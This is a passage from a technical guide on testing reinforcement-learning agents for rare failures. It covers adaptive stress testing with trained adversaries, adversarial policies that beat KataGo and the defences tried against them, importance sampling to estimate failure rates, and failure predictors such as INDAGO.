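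Kang and colleagues also compared the starting conditions that led to crashes and found almost no overlap between methods. They conclude that the methods explore different regions and that testers should combine them. The advice is sensible, but the lack of overlap is weak evidence for it, because two searches of the same small region would rarely choose exactly the same 15 numbers in BipedalWalker. Another of their experiments suggests that the crashes have a lot in common. They trained models on one method's results to recognize an approaching crash, and these models were right at least 93% of the time on the crashes and normal episodes from every other method. A stronger test of overlap would group the crashes from all the methods and count the groups that only one method found.

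### Choosing a search method

The 300 or so random episodes that a tester runs before deciding on a search can also help the tester choose a method. If the successful episodes all earn the same reward, reward cannot guide the search. If the rewards vary, the tester can make small changes to the lowest-scoring scenarios and see whether the agent comes closer to failing.

When reward is a poor guide, testers can often replace it. In a search for cases where a car injures a pedestrian, the smallest distance between the two is a better signal, because the car can nearly hit someone and still earn full reward for parking. The simplified version of MDPFuzz can use this distance instead of reward with no other change.

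The right method also depends on what the tester needs:

- To find a first failure quickly, use PRT if the hardest conditions are easy to name, and random testing if they are not.
- To collect many failures for retraining, use the simplified MDPFuzz, provided that reward or a replacement for it points towards failure.
- To find different kinds of failure, use quality-diversity search with measurements that separate the outcomes that matter.

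Kang and colleagues recommend G-Model for finding rare behaviour in complex simulators, and it produced the most behaviour clusters in CARLA. But it found nothing in 19 of 20 attempts in Lin and colleagues' MountainCar experiment, so it is worth trying on a small scale first.

Whatever the search method, some episodes should go to random testing. With one computer for ten days, the parking tester could run 28,800 episodes at 30 seconds each. If a fifth of these, 5,760, were random and none failed, the tester could put an upper bound of about 1 in 1,900 on the failure rate. The remaining 23,040 would allow five searches of about 4,600 episodes each. Five searches from different random starts are safer than one long search, which can spend all its time on variations of the first collision it finds.

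## Training an adversary to cause failures

Most of the searches described so far choose how an episode starts and then don't intervene. Some failures happen only if a disturbance comes at the right moment. A parking agent may cope with a pedestrian who walks behind the car at any steady speed, but hit one who hesitates and then hurries. If the pedestrian can move in ten ways at each of ten steps, there are 10^10 possible sequences, and random testing will rarely find one that causes a collision. The tester can instead train a second agent, the adversary, which controls the disturbances and learns which ones make the agent under test fail.

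### Adaptive stress testing as a decision problem

Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, describe a method that trains an adversary to find the most likely way for an agent to fail. The test becomes a Markov decision process in which the adversary makes the decisions and the agent under test is part of the surroundings. At each step, the adversary chooses a disturbance *x*, such as a change in a pedestrian's speed or an error in a sensor reading. The simulator applies it and lets the agent respond. The adversary's goal is to

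maximize *p*(*x*₀ | *s*₀) × *p*(*x*₁ | *s*₁) × … × *p*(*x*ₙ | *s*ₙ), provided that the episode ends in a failure

Here *p*(*x* | *s*) is the probability of disturbance *x* in state *s*, according to a model the tester supplies. Likelihood matters because an adversary free to choose any disturbance can nearly always cause a failure. For example, it can make an oncoming driver swerve into the car's lane at the last moment.

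Reinforcement learning adds up rewards instead of multiplying probabilities, so the method uses logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, give the reward in a general form:

- log *p*(*x* | *s*) for each step before the end;
- 0 if the episode ends in a failure;
- −*α* − *β* × distance if it ends without one.

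The penalty *α* is a large number. The distance term is optional and measures how far the episode was from a failure, for example by the gap between the car and the pedestrian.

Suppose a pedestrian passes behind a parking car in three steps. At each step, the pedestrian walks straight on with probability 0.90, drifts towards the car with probability 0.09 or lunges at it with probability 0.01. With *α* = 100 and *β* = 10 per metre, four of the possible episodes score as follows:

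| Pedestrian's movements | Result | Probability | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight, straight, straight | car misses by 2 m | 0.729 | −120.3 |
| Drift, straight, straight | car misses by 1 m | 0.0729 | −112.6 |
| Drift, drift, drift | collision | 0.000729 | −7.2 |
| Lunge, straight, straight | collision | 0.0081 | −4.8 |

The lunge earns the highest reward because it is 11 times as likely as the other collision. Before the adversary has found any collision, the distance term helps by scoring the near miss above the wide one. The penalty *α* has to be large. If it were 5 and there were no distance term, walking straight on would score −5.3, and an adversary that had found only the three drifts would score higher by avoiding the collision.

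Koren and colleagues note that the probability of the most likely failure is also an upper limit on the probability of any other failure. But this limit applies to each failure separately. A thousand different collisions with a probability of 0.01% each would add up to 10%, far more than the 0.81% for the lunge. The limit can also be too low if the adversary found a likely failure but missed a more likely one, which they acknowledge can happen.

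### How the adversary learns

Lee and colleagues use Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of disturbance sequences. Each run follows the tree from the start, choosing at every branch the disturbance with the highest value of

average reward + *c* × √(ln *N* / *n*)

*N* is the number of times the search has reached this branch, *n* is the number of times it has tried this disturbance there, and *c* sets how much the search explores. The second term is large for disturbances the search has rarely tried. When the run reaches the end of the tree, the search adds a new branch, finishes the episode with random disturbances and uses the total reward to update the averages along the path.

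At each step, the search chooses only a seed, a number that fixes the simulator's random choices, so it doesn't need access to the simulator's internal state. Replaying the same seeds reproduces the same episode, so an engineer can watch any failure again. There are too many seeds to try them all, so the search adds new ones slowly. With the settings that Lee and colleagues used, it has tried about 25 seeds at a branch after 100 visits.

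Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network to choose the disturbances. An early version needed access to the simulator's internal state and a separate training run for each starting condition. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (Koren and Kochenderfer, 2019) removed both requirements by using a network that bases each disturbance on the earlier ones and on the starting condition. One trained adversary can then cover a range of starting positions and speeds.

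Both methods need thousands of episodes, which may take too long in a detailed simulator. Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021), in *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, first find a failure in a cheap simulator and then transfer it with the backward algorithm:

1. Replay the cheap failure's disturbances in the detailed simulator.
2. Start new episodes a few steps before the end, and train the adversary until it causes a failure from there.
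3. Move the starting point further back and repeat until the adversary can cause the failure from the beginning.
4. Reject the failure as a product of the cheap simulator if the adversary finds nothing from five starting points in a row.

Koren and colleagues tested this on a car approaching a pedestrian crossing, with four kinds of simplification in the low-fidelity simulator. The third column of the table shows how many steps the adversary needed when it trained from scratch in the detailed simulator.

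| Simplification | Steps in the cheap simulator | Detailed steps without the cheap simulator | Detailed steps with the backward algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer time steps | 25,600 | 44,800 | 19,760 |
| Rounded numbers | 57,200 | 46,800 | 13,320 |
| No filtering of sensor noise | 112,000 | 44,800 | 18,600 |
| Much simpler perception | 100,000 | 135,000 | 6,330 |

The benefit depends on how little computation the less detailed simulator needs. With longer time steps, the two stages together took slightly more steps than training in the detailed simulator alone. In DriveSim, a detailed commercial simulator made by NVIDIA, the transfer took 4,060 steps and ten hours. At that speed, 135,000 steps would take two weeks, so training first in the less detailed simulator is clearly worthwhile there. However, this first stage can also steer the adversary away from failures that exist only in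 the detailed simulator.

### Near-collisions between aircraft

Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots about nearby aircraft and tells them whether to climb, descend or hold their course. The US aviation regulator was developing it to replace an older system, TCAS. They defined a failure as a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

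The adversary controlled how the simulated pilots flew when they were not following an instruction. The pilots obeyed every instruction, after a delay of five seconds for the first and three seconds for later ones. For encounters between two aircraft, a statistical model built from US radar data supplied the starting positions and the likelihood of each manoeuvre.

The search found near-collisions in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and 25 of 100 between three. In a separate comparison on two-aircraft encounters, random testing found none in the same computing time. Even the starting positions were likely to lead to trouble, so the 18% is not a failure rate.

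Many of the failures involved very unusual flying, such as a pilot who manoeuvred hard against an instruction before obeying it. In a more useful example, three converging aircraft all received an instruction to keep the same vertical speed, so they came closer without gaining any height separation. The system coordinated aircraft in pairs, and each aircraft had received conflicting messages from the other two. The developers already knew of this problem and were working on it.

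The differential version of the method looks for failures of one system that another avoids. It runs two simulators with the same seeds, one for each system, and rewards the adversary when the first system fails and the second does not. Lee and colleagues searched 2,700 starting positions with each system in turn as the one that should fail, and kept the ten best episodes from each search.

| System that failed | System that avoided the failure | Failures found | Starting positions they came from |
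|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS X | TCAS | 28 | 10 |
| TCAS | ACAS X | 39 | 22 |

The number of starting positions is the better comparison, since several failures from one start may be almost identical. Both counts agree with much larger random simulations, in which ACAS X had 17% to 54% fewer near-collisions. The individual failures also show a drawback of the new system. ACAS X warns later, which helps it avoid unnecessary alerts but sometimes left too little time to separate aircraft that were climbing or descending very fast.

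### Pedestrians at a crossing

In *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019) applied the method to a simulated car approaching a crossing at 25 miles per hour. At every step, the adversary set two numbers for each pedestrian's acceleration and four for errors in the car's measurements of that pedestrian's position and speed. The car braked for pedestrians in the road but ignored anyone still on the pavement. Koren and colleagues acknowledge that this driver is unsafe, but their goal was to show that the method can expose bad driving, not to design a safe car.

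| Starting condition | Simulator steps, tree search | Simulator steps, deep learning | Reward, tree search | Reward, deep learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian near the road | 491 million | 0.8 million | −131 | −62 |
| One pedestrian further back | 1.85 million | 0.8 million | −38 | −1.7 |
| Two pedestrians | 1.61 billion | 1 million | −161 | −52 |

A reward closer to zero means a more likely collision, so deep learning gave the better result each time. Part of the difference comes from small sensor errors that the tree search could not remove. Without these errors, the tree search's reward for the first start would have been −71.

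The step counts exaggerate the advantage of deep learning. Koren and colleagues multiplied the average for a single tree search by 100 to account for the repeats needed to trust the result. From the second start, a single search took about 18,500 steps on average to find its first collision, compared with 800,000 for deep learning. Tree search can therefore be the better choice when a tester needs any collision quickly, while deep learning can be better when the tester needs a likely collision.

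The second start exposed a real defect in the car, which ignored the approaching pedestrian until they stepped into the road. Koren and colleagues suggest making the car monitor the area beyond the kerb. From the other two starts, the adversary made a pedestrian turn towards the car, which gave the designers no information about how to improve the car.

### Dependence on the disturbance model

Which failure counts as most likely depends on the tester's model. In the car park example, the model treats each step as independent, but a pedestrian who drifts once may be looking at a phone and keep drifting. If the probability of another drift rises to 0.8, the three drifts have a probability of 0.09 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.058, which makes them seven times as likely as the lunge. The test would then return the drifts instead of the lunge as the most likely failure, even though the agent hasn't changed.

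The published experiments also use simulations that are unrealistic in some ways. In the crossing experiment, the simulated pedestrians on average keep walking at the same speed and in the same direction, even when a car is coming. In the aircraft simulator, pilots receive no early alerts about nearby traffic, so Lee and colleagues think that sudden manoeuvres are even rarer in reality than their model predicts.

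Measurements from ordinary use, such as the radar data, make the model more credible. Repeating the search with several plausible models also helps, because a failure that ranks near the top under all of them deserves more attention than one that depends on a single assumption.

Sometimes there is no usable model of how likely the adversary's actions are. In *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts*, Du and Driggs-Campbell (2023) tested a motorway-driving agent against an adversary that controlled the eight nearest cars. Each car could change lane in either direction, accelerate, brake or do nothing, which gives 390,625 combinations at every step, and the drivers' choices depend on one another. Du and Driggs-Campbell asked people to label situations as dangerous or safe, trained a classifier on the labels and rewarded the adversary for creating dangerous situations.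 From one of two starting conditions, the median share of time steps that broke a set of safety rules was 32%, compared with 21% when the reward was based only on the distance to the car ahead. This method finds more dangerous driving, but testers can no longer use the results to identify the most likely failure.

### Failures that are not the agent's fault

Rewarding the adversary for likely disturbances discourages absurd behaviour but doesn't prevent it. If the only way to cause a collision is for a pedestrian to run into a stationary car, the adversary will learn to do that. This is a version of the problem of unsolvable scenarios.

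In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019), Corso, Du and colleagues responded by changing the definition of a failure. They used Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of driving rules that specifies safe distances and what each road user must do when a gap becomes too small. For a car that reacts instantly, the safe distance to a stationary obstacle is *v*²/(2*b*), where *v* is the car's speed and *b* is the deceleration it must be able to reach when braking. At 11.1 metres per second and their assumed value of *b*, this is about 9 metres. A car closer than this, and also too close sideways, must decelerate at *b* or more, or its behaviour counts as improper under the rules.

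A collision then counted as a failure only if the car had behaved improperly for more than a chosen share of the episode. With the original reward, the car was not at fault in most collisions, whereas with the new one it had behaved improperly in all of them, usually for more than a quarter of the time. In one example, sensor errors caused the car not to stop for a pedestrian who walked out in front of it.

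These rules cover a car's behaviour only once a collision is close, so a car that approaches a crossing too fast and then brakes as hard as it can may count as blameless. A collision that is the pedestrian's fault may also still be avoidable, because a careful driver can often avoid a pedestrian who breaks traffic rules. It is therefore better to sort collisions by fault than to discard those in which the pedestrian was to blame.

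### Finding the same failure repeatedly

Once an adversary has found a rewarding failure, the reward gives it little incentive to find a different kind. Corso and colleagues showed this with two cars and two pedestrians at a crossing. In all 25 failures the adversary found, a pedestrian walked up to a car that had already stopped. They then added a reward for failures in which the cars and pedestrians took different paths from those in earlier failures.

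| Type of failure | Original reward | With a reward for different paths |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian comes too close to a car | 25 | 15 |
| Car comes too close to a pedestrian | 0 | 4 |
| One car comes too close to the other | 0 | 6 |

The change revealed two new types of failure without more searching, although 15 of the 25 failures were still of the unhelpful kind. Failures that follow different paths can still have the same cause. Corso and colleagues tested the rewards for fault and variety separately, so they did not show how well the two work together.

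### Adversarial opponents in Go

Games avoid some of these problems because the adversary is the other player. The tester doesn't need a disturbance model, and any loss through legal moves is a failure by the agent. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained adversaries against KataGo, then the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. In Go, players take turns placing stones and capture groups by surrounding them. KataGo had learned by playing against itself and was much stronger than any human.

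The adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could query KataGo's neural network for its response to any position, but could not see the network's internal values. Because an untrained adversary would lose every game and learn little, training started against older, weaker versions of KataGo.

The first adversary got KataGo to end the game too early. After Wang and colleagues added a rule that prevented this, the adversary lost all 1,000 games. They then trained another adversary, which learned to make KataGo form a large ring of stones and then capture it. Its win rate depended on how many positions KataGo examined before each move, a number known as "visits".

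| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

More search helped KataGo, but not enough to be a practical defence. KataGo is already stronger than any human at 4,096 visits per move, and 10 million visits take more than an hour per move on a good home computer. During most of a typical lost game, KataGo predicted with over 99% confidence that it would win, and its confidence often fell only one move before it lost the ring of stones.

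Amateurs can beat the adversary, which wins against KataGo only by exploiting a particular weakness. One member of the team, an expert player, studied its games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo program more than 90% of the time without computer help. He even won after giving KataGo nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose.

Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of no earlier case of anyone exploiting the weakness. KataGo's excellent results against ordinary opponents did not indicate that a simple strategy could beat it repeatedly.

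Training the adversary that found the weakness took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, or roughly six years on a single graphics processor. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, an approach that needs less computation. It uses quality-diversity search to find difficult game situations instead of training an adversary.

### Attempts to defend KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began adding positions from the attack to its training. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but after further training it won 47% of games against the improved version at 4,096 visits. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then tested later versions of KataGo and two other defences. One alternated between training KataGo and training a new adversary for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's type of neural network with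 a vision transformer, which processes the board differently. The team trained new adversaries against each defended program.

| Defence | New adversary's win rate at 65,536 visits |
|---|---|
| Training on positions from known attacks (May 2024 version) | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 78% |

All three adversaries used variations of the same ring attack. People find the variations no harder to handle than the original, but training KataGo on one variation did not prepare it well for the next. In an online discussion of *Beyond the Board*, a summary of this research, KataGo's developer explained that rings are rare when the program plays itself and can take a huge number of forms. Each adversary probably finds one or two weaknesses and gains nothing by finding the rest.

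The defences did make attacks harder. One adversary, trained with less than 5% of the computation used for the nine-round defence, beat the defended program in 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any one known attack took little computation. They suggest that training against a much larger collection of attacks might work, if someone finds a faster way to produce them.

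The same pattern has appeared outside games. *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes attacks on a neural network that corrects errors in quantum computers. Further training reduced an attacker's success rate from 91.2% to 16.2%, but a newly trained attacker then found a different weak point.

Tseng and colleagues tested no KataGo version later than May 2024, so their results don't show whether current versions have the same weakness. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers*, published in December 2025, still lists these attacks among the known problems of such programs. If a newer version beat the old adversaries, that would be weak evidence that the problem is gone, because earlier versions also learned to beat them and then lost to new ones.

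## Predicting failures and estimating how often they occur

KataGo lost 97% of its games against one adversary, but that figure does not measure how often it would lose to ordinary opponents, because the adversary steered every game towards a position that rarely comes up otherwise. A tester can concentrate on dangerous scenarios and still estimate a failure rate if they know how much more often each scenario occurs in testing than in use. Importance sampling uses that ratio to correct the estimate. The tester also has to identify the dangerous scenarios before running them, and a failure predictor trained on the agent's own history can often help.

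### Correcting for a biased choice of tests

The failure rate, as before, is the sum of *p*(*s*) × *f*(*s*) over all scenarios: how often each one occurs in use, times the agent's chance of failing in it. Suppose the tester draws scenarios from a different distribution, *q*(*s*), which favours dangerous ones. Multiplying and dividing each term by *q*(*s*) leaves the sum unchanged:

failure rate = sum over all scenarios of *q*(*s*) × [*p*(*s*) / *q*(*s*)] × *f*(*s*)

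This is an average over scenarios drawn from *q*, except that each failure counts as *p*(*s*)/*q*(*s*) instead of 1. That ratio is the importance weight, *w*(*s*). After *n* tests, the estimate is

estimated failure rate = (1/*n*) × sum of *w*(*s*) over the tests that ended in failure

If the tester runs a scenario ten times as often as it occurs in use, each failure in it counts as a tenth of a failure. The estimate is right on average as long as *q*, the distribution the tester draws scenarios from, gives some chance to every scenario in which the agent can fail.

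Suppose 1% of parking layouts are hard, and the agent fails in 1% of the hard ones and never in the others. Its failure rate is then 1 in 10,000, so random testing needs about 30,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing a failure. A tester who can recognize the hard layouts runs half of the tests on them.

| Layouts | Share of ordinary use | Share of tests | Weight | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
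| Hard | 1% | 50% | 0.02 | 1% |
| Easy | 99% | 50% | 1.98 | 0 |

Each test now ends in failure with probability 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.5%, so about 600 tests give a 95% chance of at least one failure. On average, 600 tests produce three failures. Weighting each failure by 0.02 gives an estimate of 3 × 0.02 / 600, or 1 in 10,000, which is the correct rate. But one set of 600 might contain one failure and another might contain six, which would give estimates of 1 in 30,000 and 1 in 5,000. Measuring the rate to within 20% still takes about 96 failures, which requires 19,200 tests here, compared with 960,000 random ones.

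The saving in tests depends on the easy layouts being safe, which the 600 tests do little to confirm. Three hundred easy layouts without a failure only show that their failure rate is probably below 1%. Since easy layouts make up 99% of ordinary use, the overall failure rate could be almost 1%, a hundred times the estimate.

### When the tests hardly reach a failing region

Suppose another 0.1% of layouts are on a steep ramp, where the agent fails one time in ten. They add 1 in 10,000 to the failure rate, which doubles it. The tester wrongly expects these layouts to be safe and uses them in only one of every 100,000 tests, so their weight is 0.001 / 0.00001 = 100.

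A set of 600 tests has a 0.06% chance of including a failure on a ramp. Nearly every set will therefore miss these failures and give an estimate of about half the true rate. A set that does include one will give an estimate of at least 100/600, or 17%. These errors cancel out over many thousands of sets, but a tester runs only one. The usual margin of error doesn't reveal the problem, because it is calculated from the variation in the observed results, which almost never include a ramp failure.

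Yang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, show this happening to a simulated car overtaking other vehicles. They chose *q* using a stand-in agent that drove more cautiously than the car under test. The stand-in avoided some crashes that the car would have had, so the tests seldom included those situations, and the estimate did not settle at the crash rate found by random testing. When they combined three stand-ins with different driving styles, the estimate matched the rate from random testing. The combination needed 4.5 million tests to reach the chosen precision, while random testing needed 123 million.

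A tester can limit this problem by drawing some tests from the operating distribution. If a tenth of the tests are random, *q*(*s*) is at least a tenth of *p*(*s*), so no weight can exceed 10 and one surprising failure cannot dominate the estimate. Overlooked failures are still hard to find. In the example, a tester would need about 300,000 tests for a 95% chance of seeing a ramp failure, ten times as many as with purely random testing.

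### Learning from weaker versions of the agent

Testers seldom know in advance which scenarios are hard. Uesato and colleagues proposed in 2018 that a failure predictor could learn this from the agent's training, and later methods build on the idea. Uesato's team tested it on two tasks. In one, a simulated humanoid had to stay on its feet from a given starting pose. In the other, a racing car had to follow a track, its shape set by 12 numbers, without hitting a wall.

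The trained humanoid fell about once in 110,000 episodes. Its training had taken fewer than 300,000 episodes, so testing the finished agent for that many would produce only two or three falls, far too few to train a predictor. Earlier versions of the agent had fallen much more often, so Uesato and colleagues trained the predictor on the results already recorded in the training log. They left out the earliest stage, when the agent failed very frequently. Besides the scenario, they told the predictor how far each version's training had progressed and how much random noise the training program was adding to its actions.

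The method assumes that weaker versions fail in ways related to the failures of the finished agent. In the simplest case,

*f*(*s*, version) = *g*(*s*) × *h*(version)

where *g* describes how hard the scenario is and *h* how prone the version is to failure. If an early version fails 1,000 times as often as the finished one, it produces examples of failure 1,000 times as fast, and the predictor can learn *g* from them. It may still get *h* wrong for the finished agent, but this does no harm, because multiplying every prediction by the same number does not change which scenarios look most dangerous. The approach breaks down if the finished agent has a new kind of failure that the earlier versions did not have.

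Uesato and colleagues searched for a failure by drawing 10,000 random starting poses, or 1,000 random tracks, and running the agent only in the scenario with the highest predicted probability of failure. If the agent passed, they drew a new batch, so one wrong prediction could not stall the search. The table gives medians for five agents per task, with the range in brackets.

| | Racing car | Humanoid |
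|---|---|---|
| Episodes to first failure, random testing | 1,000 (200–2,700) | 110,000 (60,000–180,000) |
| Episodes to first failure, with predictor | 5 (3–11) | 33 (19–56) |
| Time, random testing | 2.7 hours | 77 hours |
| Time with predictor, including its training | 6 minutes | 76 minutes |

Measured in time, the predictor was 27 times as fast for the car and 61 times as fast for the humanoid. These gains are smaller than the gains in episodes because training the predictor takes most of the time. Replaying the humanoid's recorded failures, starting with the most recent, took a median of 10,000 episodes. This is better than random testing and needs no predictor, but it took about 300 times as many episodes as using the predictor.

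These figures exclude the effort of producing the training log. That is reasonable for a company testing its own agent, but a tester who has bought an agent usually doesn't have its log.

### The square-root rule

A predictor can also help to estimate the failure rate, by giving dangerous scenarios more of the tests. It may seem natural to choose *q* in proportion to *p* × *f*, so that a scenario with four times the chance of failure gets four times as many tests. Uesato and colleagues show that if the outcome of a scenario depends partly on chance, the most precise estimate comes from

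*q*(*s*) proportional to *p*(*s*) × √*f*(*s*)

With this rule, four times the chance of failure means only twice as many tests. The square-root rule minimizes the variance of the estimate. The part of the variance that depends on *q* is the sum of *p*(*s*)² × *f*(*s*) / *q*(*s*), and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this sum is smallest under the rule.

To see why the square root matters, suppose the easy layouts in the parking example fail once in a million episodes instead of never. The square-root rule then gives almost exactly half of the tests to the hard layouts, as in the example. Choosing in proportion to *p* × *f* would give them 99% of the tests. The rare failures among the easy layouts would have such large weights that the estimate would be no more precise than one from random testing. The square-root rule is about 25 times as efficient as either random testing or the *p* × *f*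 rule. If every scenario always gives the same result, *f* is either 0 or 1, and the square-root and *p* × *f* rules are identical.

The tester can apply the rule without calculating *q* for every scenario:

1. Draw a scenario from the operating distribution.
2. Accept it with probability √*f*(*s*), using the predictor's value for *f*. If it is rejected, draw another.
3. Run the agent in the accepted scenario. If it fails, add 1/√*f*(*s*) to a running total.
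4. At the end, divide the total by the number of episodes and multiply by the average of √*f* over a large number of random scenarios.

Only step 3 needs the simulator, so the tester can reject thousands of scenarios for each one they run. A poor predictor makes the estimate less precise, but the estimate is still correct on average as long as the predictions always stay above zero.

Uesato and colleagues counted the episodes needed to estimate the true failure rate to within a factor of three 95% of the time. For the car, this took 750 episodes with the predictor and 11,000 with random testing. For the humanoid, it took 15,000 with the predictor and 510,000 with random testing. These 14-fold and 34-fold reductions are much smaller than the 198-fold and 3,100-fold reductions in the episodes needed to find a first failure, because an estimate has to cover all the ways the agent can fail, while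 a search needs only one dangerous scenario.

If a 34-fold reduction in episodes also applied to the car park, checking for pedestrian injuries would take about 650,000 episodes instead of 22 million. At 30 seconds per episode, a hundred computers would finish in a little over two days instead of 11 weeks. But this reduction would require a training log with enough pedestrian injuries or near misses to learn from.

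Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that if the predictor underrates some failures, the estimate will often be too low. They expect it to overrate failures more often, because it learns from weaker agents. For the humanoid, they also used a predictor that compares each pose with the 32 most similar ones in the log and gives a higher probability of failure when none is very close. They argue that their estimates would have varied wildly if the predictor had missed an important group of failures. This is good evidence for their two tasks, where they knew the true failure rates from 5 million random episodes for the car and 20 million for the humanoid, but a tester without such figures can't check estimates in the same way.

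### Choosing the most reliable version

A predictor can also help a developer decide which version of an agent to release. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid, taken from evenly spaced points in its training, to find the most reliable. After 500,000 episodes of random testing, more than the training had taken, 36 versions had not failed and could not be told apart. Using the predictor, the researchers soon found failures in the weak versions and selected a version more than three times as reliable as the one chosen by random testing.

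To check the result, they ran each version for another 160,000 episodes, which took 231 days of processor time in total. These runs showed that reliability did not rise steadily during training. Developers often release the last version because its average reward is usually among the highest, but for this humanoid it was not a reliable choice. Training rewards the agent for its average performance, and a fall that happens once in 100,000 episodes hardly affects the average.

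### Changing traffic only at critical moments

Uesato and colleagues' method gives each episode one weight, for its starting conditions. In traffic, much of the danger comes from what other drivers do during the episode. If the tester changes the probability of each of their manoeuvres, each manoeuvre has its own weight, and the episode's weight is the product of these weights. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, point out that the variance of importance sampling can grow exponentially with the number of variables.

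Suppose a 20-second drive has 200 steps, and the weight at each step is equally likely to be 0.7 or 1.3. The average weight is 1, but the average squared weight is 1.09 per step, which compounds to 1.09^200, or about 30 million, over the whole drive. The number of tests needed grows with this figure, so the estimate becomes useless unless the largest weights happen to fall on harmless drives. If the tester changes the traffic at only five of the steps, the figure is 1.09^5, or about 1.5.

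It therefore helps to let the other vehicles drive normally most of the time and change their behaviour only at critical moments, when a crash is possible. At such a moment, the ideal is to choose each manoeuvre with a probability proportional to

(how often drivers do this) × (probability that a crash follows)

Suppose the driver in front brakes hard in 1 of every 1,000 situations, and 10% of those lead to a crash. In the rest, the driver continues normally and 1 in 10,000 leads to a crash. Hard braking and normal driving then account for almost equal shares of crashes (0.001 × 0.1 and 0.999 × 0.0001), so the simulated driver should brake hard about half of the time. Each hard-braking run gets a weight of 0.002, which is its real probability divided by its simulated one (0.001 / 0.5).

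*Dense reinforcement learning* trains a neural network to choose these manoeuvres. Shuo Feng, Henry Liu and their colleagues introduced it for vehicle testing in *Nature* in 2023. Ordinary reinforcement learning works poorly for this task because crashes are rare and most of a drive doesn't affect whether one happens. Dense reinforcement learning removes the uncritical moments from the record and joins the critical ones. A drive with 200 steps, six of them critical, becomes a sequence of six steps that ends in a crash or a safe outcome, so the network can learn much more easily which manoeuvres lead to a crash.

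Liu and Feng give a mathematical reason why this works. If the uncritical moments contribute nothing to the learning signal on average, removing them leaves the average unchanged and can only reduce the noise. Under a further assumption, the variance falls at least in proportion to the share of critical data, so if one moment in a million is critical, the variance becomes at least a million times smaller. Keeping only the crashes would not work, because the network also has to learn from near misses.

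The University of Michigan's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (2023) describes tests in which real self-driving cars drove on an urban and a highway test track while the software added virtual traffic around them. The method sped up testing "by thousands of times" and cut the miles required by 99.99%, a factor of 10,000. Testers cannot assume the same speed-up elsewhere, because it depends on how rare the crashes are and how well the tester can predict them. In the overtaking study, Yang and colleagues used a related method with three stand-ins and achieved savings of between 27-fold and 36-fold for the three cars they tested.

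The result also depends on the model of ordinary traffic. If the model assumes that drivers brake hard once in 1,000 critical moments, but real drivers do so once in 500, the estimated rate of crashes from hard braking will be half the true rate, however many tests the tester runs. Liu and Feng note that dangerous behaviour can be as rare as one in a million, so even a small absolute error matters.

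### Searching with the predictor

The search by Uesato and colleagues can only pick the worst scenario from a random batch. If the most dangerous layouts are one in a billion, a batch of 10,000 will almost never contain one. *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models* presents a tool called INDAGO, which uses the predictor to construct dangerous scenarios instead. Its hill-climbing version works like this:

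1. Train a neural network on the training log to predict whether the agent will fail in a given scenario. Failures are rare, so each one counts for more than a pass during this training.
2. Start from a logged failure or a random scenario.
3. Make several slightly changed copies, discard any that break the rules for valid scenarios, and keep the one with the highest predicted probability of failure.
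4. Repeat until the time runs out, and then run the agent in the best scenario found.

INDAGO can make the changes at random or use the network's gradients to choose the number that affects the prediction most. For example, early in training, the parking agent may have failed in a layout with a car next to its slot. The finished agent parks there without trouble, but may fail again if it starts facing the opposite way. INDAGO can find such a combination without running the agent at every step of the search.

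On parking, humanoid and driving tasks, INDAGO found 50% more failures than the sampling method of Uesato and colleagues, and the agent's behaviour in those failures was 74% more varied. But INDAGO can start from logged failures, and the comparison did not distinguish new failures from rediscovered ones. When Xu and colleagues repeated the comparison and counted only new failures, the advantage of searching depended on the task. With a single neural network as the predictor and 50 tests, hill climbing found 4.8 new failures on the parking task, compared with 2.0 for ranking random scenarios. On the humanoid task, ranking found slightly more, with 11.6 compared with 10.8 for hill climbing.

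A follow-up tool, INDAGO-Nexus, also favors scenarios that differ from one another (*The Pursuit of Diversity*, 2025). Neither tool gives a failure rate, and most guided searches don't either.

### Stale labels in the training log

A training log records whether the agent failed during training, but it can be out of date when testing starts because the agent kept learning. The recorded failures may also have come from the random actions that training programs add so that an agent tries new things. Besides the parking log, Xu and colleagues checked two others by rerunning their scenarios with the finished agents.

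| Task | Scenarios rerun | Failures that now passed | Passes that now failed | Share of failures, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 4,547 | 71 | 20 | 2.6% → 1.4% |
| Humanoid | 10,658 | 439 | 406 | 7.0% → 6.6% |
| DonkeyCar (driving by camera) | 5,162 | 227 | 291 | 11.5% → 12.8% |

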